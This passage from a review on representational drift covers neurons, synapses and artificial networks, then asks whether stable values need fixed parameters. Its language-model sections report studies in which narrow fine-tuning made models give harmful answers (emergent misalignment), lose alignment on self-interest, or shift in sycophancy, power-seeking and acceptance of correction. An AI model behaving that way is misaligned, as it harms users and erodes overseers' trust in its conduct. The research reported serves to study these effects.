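In a second version, units could not have negative activity. Each came to respond to one part of a ring of stimuli, much as a place cell responds to one part of a track. These fields moved, disappeared and returned, while the share of active units stayed constant. The Simons Foundation's *Computational Model Uncovers New Insights Into How Our Brains Store Information* notes the testable prediction that neurons whose synapses turn over faster should drift faster. But the model has no downstream area, so it doesn't explain how the rest of the brain would adjust to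 the rotation.

Noise can also push the weights in a consistent direction. *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* (Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak, 2024) illustrates this with a network that has only two parameters, a and b, and an error of (ab)². The error is zero whenever b = 0, whatever the value of a. If noise nudges b to 0.1, the error is 1 when a = 10 but only 0.01 when a = 1. Gradient descent mostly corrects this by returning b to zero, but it also reduces a slightly. Over many nudges, a drifts toward smaller values, where the same noise causes less error.

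The researchers then trained a larger network to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor. Learning had three overlapping phases. Performance improved quickly at first. Over a much longer period, more and more hidden units fell silent and the remaining ones became more informative about position, while performance stayed the same. Silent units make a network more robust because small changes in their weights have no effect. Finally, the share of active units leveled off, but individual units kept changing their tuning indefinitely. With ordinary gradient descent and no noise, nothing changed after the network had learned the task.

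Khatib and colleagues had seen a similar trend toward fewer, more informative cells in CA1, and Ratzon and colleagues found it in three other sets of CA1 recordings. The trend fits the second phase of the model, but nobody measured the animals' synapses, and ordinary learning could also explain it.

The noise can come from learning itself as well as from faulty synapses. A network that learns from one example at a time receives a slightly different correction from each, even after it has mastered the task. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) showed that these corrections are enough to cause drift, and that the drift is slower for stimuli the network sees more often. Schoonover and colleagues also saw slower drift in mice that smelled familiar odors daily.

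Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, traced much of this noise to things the network has learned to ignore. A trained network makes no correction if an input contains only relevant features, because it already represents them well. It also makes none if the input contains only irrelevant features, because it doesn't respond to them. But when the two occur together, some of the irrelevant variation leaks into the weights. In one simple network, the drift rate is approximately:

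D ≈ (η³λ²/8) × (m − 1)(n − m)

The network represents m of the n dimensions of its input, and λ is the variance of each ignored dimension, relative to 1 for the others. Doubling λ makes the drift caused by the ignored dimensions four times as fast. Synaptic noise adds a term, ¼ησ²(m − 1), that does not depend on the ignored stimuli. Experimenters could help to separate the two causes by varying the number of distracting odors around a mouse. Pashakhanloo found no experiment that had examined the effect of irrelevant stimuli.

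Randomly switching off units during training causes drift too. According to *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, this drift closely resembles the kind seen in the visual cortex of mice, where the most active neurons tend to become less active. Because drift has so many possible sources, researchers who find it in a brain area can infer little about its cause unless they also measure its direction and what changes its speed.

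### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

These models mostly continue training on a single task. Animals also have to learn new things without forgetting old ones, which artificial networks are notoriously bad at. Van der Veldt and colleagues proposed that drift is compatible only with methods for reducing forgetting that leave the parameters free to change. Si and Qin (2026) tested this idea by comparing several methods in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*.

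They trained image-recognition networks on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five new categories of photograph. After every task, they showed the network the same set of images from the first task and measured how its code for them had changed. They compared four learning rules:

- **Ordinary training** used only the current task. The network learned each new task but quickly forgot the earlier ones.
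- **Elastic weight consolidation** penalized changes to weights that had mattered for earlier tasks. The code barely changed, but the network learned later tasks poorly.
- **Learning without Forgetting** penalized changes in the network's outputs, leaving the weights free. The network forgot less than with ordinary training and kept learning, while its code drifted at an intermediate rate.
- **Replay** mixed stored examples from earlier tasks into the training. The network remembered the old tasks best and learned the new ones, and its code drifted steadily.

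The penalty in elastic weight consolidation is:

(c/2) × Σ Fₖ(θₖ − θₖ*)²

θₖ is a weight's current value, θₖ* is its value after an earlier task, Fₖ estimates how much it mattered for that task, and c sets the overall strength. Si and Qin used only one very strong setting in the main comparison, and they did not match the methods on how well they retained old tasks or learned new ones. The results therefore don't show that protecting weights always prevents new learning.

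In a second experiment, the researchers kept replay but added a penalty for changing the code for the first task. As they strengthened the penalty, the code drifted less and performance on the first task stayed the same, but the network became worse at learning new tasks. Drift could be useful for learning, or it could be an unavoidable side effect of the weight changes that learning requires. Van der Veldt and colleagues favor the second explanation.

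Si and Qin also trained networks with feedback connections on 18 tasks of the kind psychologists give monkeys, such as responding to a cue after a delay. With replay, accuracy on nearly every earlier task stayed at 95 percent or higher. Between the first and last stages of training, the correlation between a network's activity patterns on the same trials fell to 0.59. Each unit's average activity was more stable (about 0.63) than the timing of its activity within a trial (about 0.43).

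Replay preserves behavior partly because it retrains the readout along with the rest of the network, much as daily practice may have done in the parietal experiment.

### Language models whose parts change

Language models are much larger networks that learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) examined OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for writing computer code, at 35 points in its initial training. The first point came after 4 billion tokens of text and the last after 2 trillion.

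For each of 169 elements of the programming language Python, such as the word that begins a loop, Wilam identified the 5 percent of the model's neurons that responded most to it. Repeating the test with different surrounding code gave sets that overlapped by 84 percent, so measurement noise accounts for an apparent turnover of about 16 percent. Over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps late in the record, turnover was about 46 percent. It slowed during training but stayed above the noise level for all 169 elements.

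Wilam could measure behavior for only the 16 elements after which the grammar restricts what comes next. The model's predictions at these points stopped improving within the first 4 percent of training and then mostly stayed level. Wilam tested which neurons the predictions depended on by removing sets of neurons. At the end of training, removing the set identified at that point increased the prediction error by 0.40 units more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the set identified at the 4 percent mark increased it by only 0.14 units more, too little to distinguish from chance. The model had therefore kept the skill while largely replacing the neurons it relied on.

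Neurons that left a set often came back. About 57 percent of departures ended in a return, compared with 17 percent for similar neurons outside the set. This suggests that a lasting pool of neurons can perform the function, and that the members in use keep changing. Wilam thinks the best explanation is that training moves the model among equivalent solutions. However, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's theory predicts that more common elements would have more stable neurons, and they did not. The model was also still learning other things, which might have displaced some of the neurons.

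This evidence comes from a single model, and other work has found more stability. Wilam cites Yao and colleagues (2026), who studied how the Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. After accuracy had settled, the components that pass information between words kept changing, but the circuit for agreement shrank to a few dozen neurons that largely persisted. The amount of drift researchers find may depend on whether they follow a small group of essential neurons or the thousands that respond to something.

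Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) followed the shape of four models' internal activity during a form of fine-tuning that adds relatively few adjustable parameters. In three of the models, the activity reorganized substantially while the share of harmful requests they refused stayed at about 2 to 3 percent. In the fourth, Phi-3, refusals rose to between 8 and 40 percent. Refusal rate is a coarse measure, however, and a more sensitive test showed that the models' predictions of the next token had changed, so their behavior was stable only in how often they refused harmful requests.

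### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning can also change behavior far outside what its examples cover. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer a partial explanation for the spread. They compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that it shifted in similar directions for the training examples and for unrelated test questions. If the same internal directions affect many kinds of answer, a correction learned from one kind will alter the others. The effect varied across questions, and the models' activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would become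 worse. They also varied the training schedule, but found no clear way for the models to learn the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

The content of the training examples also matters. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful content made models less aligned on questions about self-interest, but fine-tuning on correct advice did not. Both kinds of training changed measurements of the models' internal activity, so an internal change alone was not evidence of a change in disposition. The loss of alignment was concentrated in a few of the dispositions tested, so a score averaged over all of them would have missed it.

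Even harmless training material can change a model's behavior in unrelated areas. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four models further on mathematics or programming and tested each on 15 aspects of conduct, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and acceptance of correction, for a total of 60 scores. When the models learned by imitating example solutions, 18 of the 60 scores shifted by more than the researchers' margin of 5 percentage points, and the average change was 5.0 points. Improvements were about as common as declines. When the models learned by trial and error, with rewards for answers that a program could check, only 3 scores shifted that much, and the average change was 1.5 points.

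The same study shows why the total amount of internal change can be a misleading measure of behavioral change. During training by imitation, some behaviors, such as agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence, worsened and then partly recovered, while the models' internal activity kept moving away from its starting point.

Elcock and colleagues found a more specific measure more informative. For each of seven traits, they measured the distance between a model's average activity on examples that showed the trait and its average activity on examples that did not. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behavior, with correlations ranging from 0.57 for cooperating with other AI systems to 0.95 for seeking power. Internal changes can therefore help predict behavior if researchers know which ones to measure.

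The size of a parameter change poorly predicts the size of the behavioral change. In the two-unit network, swapping the hidden units changes six weights by 1 each without affecting the output, but changing one weight by 0.1 does affect it. In the one layer of OpenCoder that Wilam measured, the weight matrices grew by more than 80 percent over the recorded training. Most of that training took place after the tested predictions had leveled off. Fine-tuning on either harmful or correct advice changes a model's weights, but only the harmful advice made the models less aligned on self-interest. A stricter comparison would use harmful and harmless training that changed the weights by equal amounts.

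Developers who want to preserve a model's behavior can therefore limit changes in its outputs instead of its weights. Elcock and colleagues did this in two of their models by penalizing differences between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original's. With the strongest penalty, the average shift in behavior fell from 4.7 to 2.3 percentage points. The penalty also reduced some improvements, because it pulls a model toward its earlier behavior whether or not that behavior was good.

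## How the cases compare and what keeps behavior stable

Artificial networks can keep producing the same outputs while their weights and internal representations change. This is harder to establish in animals, because few experiments have tracked both neural changes and behavior in the same animals over long periods.

| Case | Followed for | What changed | What persisted | Behavior in the same animals |
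|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical spines (Yang and colleagues) | Up to 18.5 months | About 14 percent of spines lost in five months | Most adult spines | Skill compared with spines over one week |
| Hippocampal spines (Attardo and colleagues) | 46 days | Spines lasted about 10 days on average | Few spines, if any | No memory test |
| Hippocampal synapses in artificial hibernation (Lin and colleagues) | 48 hours | More than half of synapses disappeared | Memory of two tasks; place fields | Memory tested after waking; synapses counted in different mice at each stage |
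| Place cells (Ziv and colleagues) | 45 days | Which cells were active | Location of recurring fields | Running on a track, which needs little memory |
| Parietal neurons (Driscoll and colleagues) | 3 to 8 weeks | Tuning of 80 percent of location-tuned neurons in 30 days | A sequence covering the route | Yes, above 90 percent correct |
| Piriform neurons (Schoonover and colleagues) | 32 days | Nearly all odor responses | Share of neurons responding to each odor | Fear of one odor, up to 16 days |
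| Song neurons (Liberti, Markowitz and colleagues) | 5 days | Activity of 40 percent of cells | Timing of most cells | Yes |
| Song neurons (Katlowitz and colleagues) | Up to 57 days | Very little | Number and timing of bursts | Yes |
| Motor neurons in rats (Jensen and colleagues) | Up to about six weeks | Firing patterns, slowly | Most of each neuron's pattern | Yes, with video of the movement |
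| Orbitofrontal neurons during juice choices | Up to 40 weeks | Modest drift | What single neurons encoded | Yes |
| Neurons in a code model (Wilam) | 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens | About 46 percent of each set over 20,000 to 30,000 steps | Quality of predictions | Yes, for 16 of 169 elements |

### Brain area, practice and level of measurement

Codes changed most in the piriform cortex, the hippocampus and the parietal cortex, and least in the rats' motor areas, the orbitofrontal cortex and, in the better of the two studies, the finches' song area. Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, suggest that this is partly because areas that deal directly with sense organs or muscles need a consistent code, while areas that keep learning have more changeable ones. The review *The brain in motion* cites an experiment in which mice with faster spine turnover in the retrosplenial cortex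 before training later learned better. This is consistent with a link between turnover and the capacity to learn, but it is only a correlation. The piriform cortex doesn't fit Rule and O'Leary's explanation well, because it is only two synapses from the nose and its code changed almost completely in a month.

The cases also differ in how often the animals practiced. The parietal mice, the rats and the finches repeated their tasks regularly, so feedback could have corrected errors as they arose. The best evidence that a skill can last without practice comes from the mice that reached for seeds after a four-month break, but the researchers tracked their spines rather than their neural codes. The mice that feared an odor went 16 days without smelling it, which was too short a time for the code to change completely. No case combines a complete change of code with a long break from the task.

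Repetition can slow drift or speed it up. Daily exposure slowed it in odor codes, while more time on a track sped it up in the hippocampus. Eppler and colleagues describe a model by Devalle and colleagues (2024) that can produce both results. In the model, the effect of repeating a stimulus depends on how much the network has learned about other stimuli in between.

Synaptic turnover does not reliably predict drift in activity. In CA1, recurring place fields outlasted most spines. In the cortex, by contrast, most spines lasted for months in the areas that Yang and colleagues imaged, but most location-tuned parietal neurons changed within one month. This cortical comparison is loose because the spine and activity data come from different areas, and a lasting spine can change in strength.

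### A stable minority

A small group of stable synapses or neurons could carry the behavior while the others come and go. Fauth and van Rossum (2019), in *Self-organized reactivation maintains and reinforces memories despite synaptic turnover*, describe this as the hypothesis of two pools of synapses, and note that stable inhibition might be particularly important. The long-lived cortical spines and the place fields that lasted 40 days in a difficult maze fit this explanation best. The parietal cortex fits it badly, because its least consistent neurons were the more informative ones where the mice needed the area. The piriform cortex also fits it badly, because few of its neurons were stable.

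Interventions have only partly tested this explanation. Shrinking spines with light erased a skill only in the first day or so after training, long before turnover would have replaced many cortical spines. Finches eventually recovered their song after researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in their song area. The only test after long turnover was in Wilam's code model, which by the end of training no longer clearly depended on the neurons it had used early on.

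### Null directions and preserved geometry

Behavior could also remain stable without stable neurons if drift is confined to null directions or preserves the code's geometry. Many models of drift include a constraint of this kind, according to *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*.

The parietal recordings partly support the null-direction explanation, since fixed weights worked for one to two weeks, but Rule and colleagues expect any fixed readout to fail eventually. In CA1, a fixed comparison still told boxes apart after 19 days or more, though this is an easier task. In the piriform cortex, a fixed readout failed within about a month. Null directions may therefore protect behavior for days or weeks, but probably not for many months. All this evidence comes from recordings, and none of these experiments pushed activity along a null direction to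 see whether the animal behaved the same.

Drift might even make a memory sturdier. *Stability through plasticity* presents a model in which drift tends to carry memories toward sparse patterns of activity, which are more stable than the patterns that learning first produces. The model can completely prevent new learning from disturbing old memories, but only if the network has one hidden layer and stores fewer memories than it has input neurons.

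The figure-8 maze, CA1 box and olfactory bulb cases support preserved geometry. Eppler and colleagues add the mouse auditory cortex, where responses to 15 pure tones drifted over days while the similarities among the tones stayed largely the same. They also report that Noda and colleagues (2025) disturbed these similarities by destroying selected neurons in this area, and that the map recovered within days. Some process therefore seems to maintain the geometry actively. But preserved geometry alone would not keep behavior stable, because the readout may still have to change.

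### Relearning familiar surroundings

Eppler and colleagues propose that the process is statistical learning, in which people and animals pick up regularities from experience, usually without reward or instruction. Infants, for example, find the boundaries between words partly by tracking how often one syllable follows another. Psychologists usually study such learning when something is new, but Eppler and colleagues argue that it must also continue in familiar surroundings, because random synaptic change would otherwise erase what the brain has learned about them.

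Suppose an area has 1,000 neurons, and two similar sounds each activate 100 of them, with 30 in common. If random change eventually reassigned every neuron, the two groups would share only about 10 neurons (100 × 100 ÷ 1,000), and the overlap would no longer indicate to other areas that the sounds are similar. Under the proposal, the sounds' shared features stay the same in the environment, and each encounter with the sounds strengthens connections that reflect those features. This pulls the overlap back toward 30, though the particular neurons in it can keep changing.

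Eppler, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a sign of such learning in recordings from the auditory cortex, according to CRM, the Catalan mathematics research center where Eppler works. If two neurons responded to similar sounds on one day, their responses to repeats of the same sound tended to vary together a few days later. Varying together did not, in turn, predict that two neurons would later respond to similar sounds. These shared fluctuations are a rough indication of how neurons are connected, so activity seems to have shaped the wiring, as Hebb proposed. A model reproduced the data only when it combined Hebbian learning with random synaptic change.

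Bauer and colleagues (2024) deprived mice of normal visual input in an experiment that Eppler and colleagues also review. This changed the direction in which tuning in the visual cortex drifted, but not how much it drifted. Experience may therefore affect the direction of drift without being its main cause.

CRM reports that Eppler is now considering another explanation for stable similarities. Networks with random connections tend to preserve the similarities among their inputs. If the inputs stay stable, a network could keep the geometry of its code without relearning, even as its wiring changes. The piriform cortex is hard to explain this way. Its inputs from the olfactory bulb are fairly stable and connect almost at random, yet the similarities among its odor codes changed. However, the test odors were very different from one another, so there was little similarity to preserve. Statistical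 learning can explain the result more easily, because the mice rarely smelled those odors and had little opportunity to relearn how they relate.

### Correction by practice and feedback

A downstream area could keep reading a drifting code correctly by learning from its errors. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, a simulated network kept performing well because its readout weights continually realigned with its drifting hidden layer. When the researchers froze the readout and let the hidden weights drift without a learning signal, the network performed much worse. However, this comparison changed two things at once, because the learning signal had also limited how the hidden layer could drift.

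In animals, the signal could be a reward or, for finches, the sound of their own song. No experiment has withheld feedback from animals for months while recording a drifting code that their behavior depends on. Feedback from practice can't explain why seed-reaching and fear of an odor survived a break. In those cases, either the old readout still worked or something else corrected it.

### A readout that corrects itself

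Rule and O'Leary asked whether a readout could follow a drifting code using only its own activity. They simulated 100 neurons that each respond to part of a track and gradually change which part. A readout neuron receives input from all of them and starts out responding to one location. Its firing rate is:

y = exp(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b)

Here x is the firing rate of a drifting neuron, w is the strength of its synapse, and b sets the threshold. The readout neuron also has homeostatic targets, which are levels that its average firing and the variation in its firing should return to. Correction then works as follows:

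1. Some inputs that used to fire at the readout's preferred location move elsewhere. The readout now fires less at that location, but still more than anywhere else, because the inputs that left have scattered.
2. As a result, the readout's firing varies less along the track than its target.
3. The shortfall turns on Hebbian learning, which strengthens whichever inputs are active when the readout fires. These include neurons that have only recently begun to fire at the preferred location.
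4. Once the variation is back at its target, this learning stops.

The learning rule is:

Δw ∝ δ(⟨xy⟩ − cw) − ρw

The change in a synapse's strength, Δw, depends on δ, the recent shortfall in variation, and on ⟨xy⟩, the average product of input and output along the track. The terms with c and ρ gradually weaken synapses that learning does not reinforce. The rule corrects synapses using the readout's own output and a target for how much that output should vary, and it does not use the animal's true position.

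The method works only if correction happens before too many inputs have moved. Suppose ten inputs of strength 1 fire at location A, giving a drive of 10. If two move, the drive at A is still 8 and the drive anywhere else is at most 2, so the readout can recruit replacements for A. But if eight move before any correction, and three of those now fire at B, the drive is 2 at A and 3 at B. The same rule will then strengthen the inputs for B, and the readout will signal the wrong place even though its level of activity is normal.

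In the main simulations, the rule ran each time the code had completed about 5 percent of a full change. A readout that adjusted only its sensitivity eventually switched to a random new location. With Hebbian learning, the readout kept its location while every input changed its tuning twice.

A group of such readouts still deteriorates eventually, because Hebbian learning favors the few locations where the inputs vary most. Making the readout neurons compete kept them spread along the track, but noise could still make them swap locations. The most durable versions added connections among the readout neurons that stored which of them should fire together. These connections act as an internal model because they let the group correct a neuron whose activity doesn't fit the others'.

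Rule and O'Leary matched the simulated drift to recordings from three of Driscoll's mice and assumed one round of correction a day. In the simulation, a readout with fixed weights worked for about 10 days, one with Hebbian learning and homeostasis for a few months, and one with an internal model for over a year. These durations are estimates of what the mechanism could achieve, not measurements of how long any mouse's readout lasts.

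Even with an internal model, correction can fail if it is too infrequent. One simulated version became unstable when corrections were more than about a quarter of the drift's time constant apart. For the parietal recordings, with a time constant of 45 days, that would be roughly 11 days, although the simulation had less day-to-day noise than the real data. After that long, the code's correlation with its earlier form would be about exp(−0.25), or 0.78. In the piriform cortex, the R² of 0.31 after 16 days corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.56. If the mice's fear of the odor depended on this kind of correction, their brains probably had to reactivate the odor's code within those 16 days, perhaps during sleep.

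Correction can also fail when the environment gives the neural code no landmarks. On a circular track every location is equivalent, so all the readouts can slowly rotate together without mismatching. A T-shaped maze prevents this. Large random changes in the readout's own synapses also disrupt correction, though an internal model makes the readout more tolerant of them.

This model is also difficult to use as an explanation of lasting memory, because the versions that last over a year rely on connections that Rule and O'Leary held fixed. They justify this by pointing to brain areas with stable codes, but the drifting code then stays readable partly because another part of the circuit does not drift.

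### Assemblies that exchange their neurons

*Drifting Assemblies for Persistent Memory* (Kalle Kossio, Goedeke and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model in which a memory can eventually lose all its original neurons. Each memory is an assembly, a group of strongly interconnected neurons that tend to fire together. Random activity or synaptic turnover sometimes loosens a neuron's ties to one assembly and lets it join another. *Reduced stochastic models reveal the mechanisms underlying drifting cell assemblies* (Goedeke, Klos and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons that stay in one assembly for long periods and then switch quickly to another.

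Because neurons switch gradually, most of an assembly is still in place when a new neuron joins. When the assembly becomes active, plasticity can strengthen the new neuron's connections with the other members and with the assembly's input and output neurons. Homeostatic plasticity helps keep the assemblies intact. The correcting signal in this model is the shared activity of the remaining members. If most of them left before the assembly was next active, too little of the old pattern would presumably remain to guide the new neurons' connections.

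*Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics* explains that an assembly can be traced by comparing its membership over short intervals, even if all its original neurons are eventually replaced. In two simulated networks that differed only in how fast their synapses learned, assemblies were stationary when learning was slower and drifted when it was faster. So the plasticity that repairs a memory can also make it drift.

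Fauth and van Rossum propose that a network's own activity can regularly reactivate its assemblies and strengthen them, even without practice. Replay directed by the hippocampus is another possible source of reactivation, but they doubt it is the only one, citing the patient H.M., who kept many old memories after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus.

Rule and O'Leary point out that assembly models store separate items, whereas a position on a track varies continuously. Assemblies may therefore be a better model for recognizing a feared odor, and self-healing codes may be better for navigating a maze. Both mechanisms have been shown only in simulations. Kalle Kossio and colleagues say their mechanism explains how fear memories change over time in experiments, but nobody has blocked the proposed correction in an animal to see whether the memory fails.

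### Lobster circuits and regulation toward a target

Homeostatic targets may also explain stable behavior that involves no memory. In crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of neurons drives stomach muscles. Three types of neuron fire in a fixed order to produce the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this kind of circuit to find out how precisely its parameters must be set.

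Their model had one neuron of each type and seven synapses. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, which gave 20,250,000 circuits. To decide which ones worked, they compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Some of these circuits produced almost the same rhythm although many of their parameters differed at least threefold.

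Many circuits worked, but they were only about one in 45 of the total, and one synapse almost always had to be weak. A circuit whose parameters changed at random would therefore probably lose the rhythm unless something corrected it. Prinz and colleagues suggest that each animal's circuit has a target level of activity, and that its neurons adjust their synapses and ion channels until they reach it. Since many settings meet the target, the neurons need not restore the old ones. Raman and O'Leary use the same reasoning to explain compensation in memory circuits.

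In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits vary as widely as the simulation allows. Measurements do show severalfold differences between animals in the ion channels of the same identified neuron, but they don't show that one animal's circuit moves from one solution to another. Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions can also respond differently to stress such as extreme temperatures. The later simulations in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* started from 100 different working circuits, and changing the synapses did less harm than changing the neurons' own ion channels.

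Interventions provide some evidence of regulation. When researchers altered the expression of one ion-channel gene in this circuit, neurons compensated by changing the density of another channel. But this compensation did not depend on the neurons' activity, so it can't have worked by comparing activity with a target. Other experiments have found adjustments that do depend on activity, mostly in single neurons or synapses. Prinz and colleagues left open whether such local adjustments are enough to keep a whole circuit's output stable, or whether the animal also needs feedback on that output, for example from its muscles.

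## Whether stable values need unchanging parameters

When a mouse forgets a maze rule, it makes wrong turns that researchers can count. A change in a value is harder to detect, because a value applies to many situations and most of them never come up.

### What it means for a value to stay the same

A value is a lasting disposition to prefer, pursue or avoid certain things across situations. It stays the same over a period if the animal or person would make like choices in like situations at the start and at the end, including situations that are new to them. If f(s) is the choice in situation s, the condition is:

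f(s) at the end ≈ f(s) at the start, for every s that the value covers

An animal's situation has to include its bodily state and what it expects. A thirsty mouse stops licking for water once it has drunk enough, or once an odor no longer predicts water, but it may value water just as much the next time it is thirsty. A mouse might also keep licking out of habit after it has lost interest in water. An animal's choices can therefore change while its values stay the same, and repeating a choice in one situation is only limited evidence of a stable value.

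This definition does not specify what produces the choices. If a value were instead defined as a particular pattern of synaptic strengths, stable values would need unchanging parameters by definition, and no experiment could help answer the question.

### Three views of where the stability comes from

On the fixed-parameter view, a value lasts because the synaptic strengths that produce it stay the same. A fixed circuit doesn't need practice, feedback or a standard to correct itself against, so this view gives the simplest explanation of how mice kept a reaching skill through four months without practice. In some of the artificial networks that van der Veldt and colleagues review, designers likewise freeze the part that has learned a task and train other parts on later tasks, which can guarantee stable behavior on the earlier task.

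Changes in neurons' excitability may cause neural codes to drift, so drift doesn't refute this view. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* presents a model in which these changes shift a neuron's tuning only within a limited distance of an anchor point. The model predicts that neurons should not completely reverse their tuning, whereas models with noisy synapses allow this. The tuning of some parietal neurons jumped to a new part of the maze, which fits the excitability model less well, though changes in the neurons' inputs could also have caused the jumps.

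Some learned values last a long time. Kim (2021), in *Brain substrates for automatic retrieval of value memory*, reviews experiments in which monkeys learned that some abstract images came with a drink and others did not. The monkeys later still tended to look at the images that had brought a reward, even when looking earned nothing, and such a bias lasted more than a month. Neurons in the tail of the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain, responded more to those images, and value signals in this and nearby regions lasted up to a year or more. Silencing the caudate tail impaired the bias. The experiments show that a learned value can persist after the rewards stop, but they don't show that the same synapses stored it throughout.

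Even a synapse that keeps its strength needs upkeep, because its molecules break down within days. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, studied two proteins that help keep synapses strong. Mice learned to avoid one sector of a rotating platform, where they received shocks. Four weeks later, the researchers injected the hippocampus with a drug that disrupts the interaction between the proteins. Two days later, after the drug had cleared, the five treated mice no longer remembered the sector, while five control mice still did.

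The researchers propose that pairs of the two proteins join into larger groups. When one molecule breaks down, the rest of the group acts as a template for its replacement. They predicted this structure using the program AlphaFold 3 and a mathematical model. If they are right, a synapse's strength is a fixed parameter at the level of the circuit, maintained by replacing molecules as they break down. The fixed-parameter view would then apply only to the synapse's strength and not to its material.

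The maintained-function view extends this idea to whole circuits. Ongoing processes preserve a relation between situations and choices by repeatedly restoring it as synapses and neurons change. For perception, Eppler and colleagues argue that a sensory code mainly conveys how similar things are to one another, so different groups of neurons can produce the same percept at different times. They compare the learning that preserves these similarities to herding cats because it takes constant effort. By analogy, a value might consist in how options compare with each other, regardless of which neurons represent them.

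The best argument that values can stay stable without unchanging parameters is that the brain already has to compensate for a lot of random synaptic change, and Raman and O'Leary's simulations suggest that it can do so without a fixed set of synaptic strengths.

On the third view, a small fixed core keeps values stable while other parts change. In the self-healing simulations by Rule and O'Leary, the readouts that lasted longest all relied on some connections that never changed. The monkey experiments suggest a similar division. Neurons toward the front of the caudate nucleus tracked values that switched from one block of trials to the next, while those in its tail kept the old values. But silencing the tail affects every synapse there, so it does not show that a fixed subset stores the value. To support the core view, researchers would have to find such a subset and show that the rest of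 the circuit can change while the subset stays fixed.

### The argument for maintained function, premise by premise

The case for the maintained-function view can be set out in five premises:

1. The synapses and neural codes behind a learned behavior change over weeks or months.
2. The behavior stays the same while they change.
3. Redundancy can't explain this indefinitely, so some process must keep correcting the behavior.
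4. The circuits behind values work in the same way.
5. Constant behavior on a familiar task is good evidence of a constant disposition.

If all five are true, a value can stay the same without unchanging parameters.

The parietal maze experiment supports the first two premises over several weeks, in a brain area the mice needed for the task. Nobody has shown that both hold over many months in animals that were not practicing.

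Researchers have inferred the need for correction from recordings such as those that Rule and colleagues analyzed, but nobody has tested it by blocking correction in an animal. Artificial networks provide firmer evidence that correction can work, because researchers know that the training itself corrects a network trained with replay. These networks show that a function can outlast the parameters that first produced it, but not that brains preserve their functions in this way.

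The premise that value circuits drift is weaker, because most of the evidence for drift comes from codes for places, odors and maze positions. Researchers who followed individual frontal neurons, including Ottenheimer and colleagues, found value codes that look steadier than these.

Circuits for innate drives can change too. *Dynamic encoding of social threat and spatial context in the hypothalamus* describes recordings from a region involved in aggression and defense, in mice that lost fights on two separate days. The mice behaved similarly both times, but activity patterns during close encounters differed significantly. This change may reflect learning from the first defeat rather than drift. The review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that in sexually inexperienced male mice, neurons in the same region responded similarly to males and females. The responses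 diverged after sexual experience, but only when the mice began to mount and fight. Because this second change accompanied new behavior, it is learning rather than drift.

Sensory drift can cut a value neuron off from the odor it responds to, even if the value neuron has not changed. To prevent this, synapses from the neurons that now respond to the odor must strengthen, and synapses from those that no longer respond must weaken so that other odors do not acquire the value by accident. A stable value code therefore needs changing synapses if its only input is a drifting sensory code, but it might not if it also has a steadier source of input.

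The last premise is the hardest to defend. Suppose a choice depends on two features of a situation:

Output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The weights start at (2, 0), and the second feature is absent (x₂ = 0) from every situation the animal practices. If w₁ changes, the output becomes wrong and practice can correct it. But w₂ could drift from 0 to 5 without affecting any practiced response. If the animal then met a situation in which both features equal 1, the output would be 7 instead of 2.

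In the two-layer networks that Braun and colleagues analyzed, weights that act only on kinds of input missing from the training data can take any value without raising the training error. In a more restricted set of solutions, the network's output does not respond to such inputs. Learning that favored these solutions would keep responses to new situations more predictable, but it isn't known whether learning in the brain favors them.

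New situations usually share features with familiar ones, and practice protects the response to those features. A value may therefore be safer from drift than the example suggests, especially if a person acts on it in many different settings. But none of the animal experiments described above tested the same animals in comparable new situations before and after a long period of drift. They show that particular responses were stable, but we would have to infer that a wider disposition is stable too.

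None of the experiments on mice and monkeys tracked a human moral value either. A commitment to honesty applies to situations that may look and sound nothing alike. It also involves language and reasons, and people can examine it and decide to give it up. The experiments weaken the argument that a lasting commitment must have an equally lasting physical part, but they don't show how the brain stores a moral value, how long the value would last without use, or whether its neural code drifts.

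### What the corrections are measured against

The strongest objection to the maintained-function view is that a process needs some standard for what a function should be in order to restore it. If that standard changes, the process will "correct" the function toward the wrong target. Something must therefore stay fixed, so the maintained-function view seems to reduce to the core view.

Existing models support this. Besides the fixed connections, Rule and O'Leary's simulation has two other fixed references. One is the set of homeostatic targets, which come from the readout's activity before any drift. The other is the constant relation between the outside world and the signals that reach the drifting neurons.

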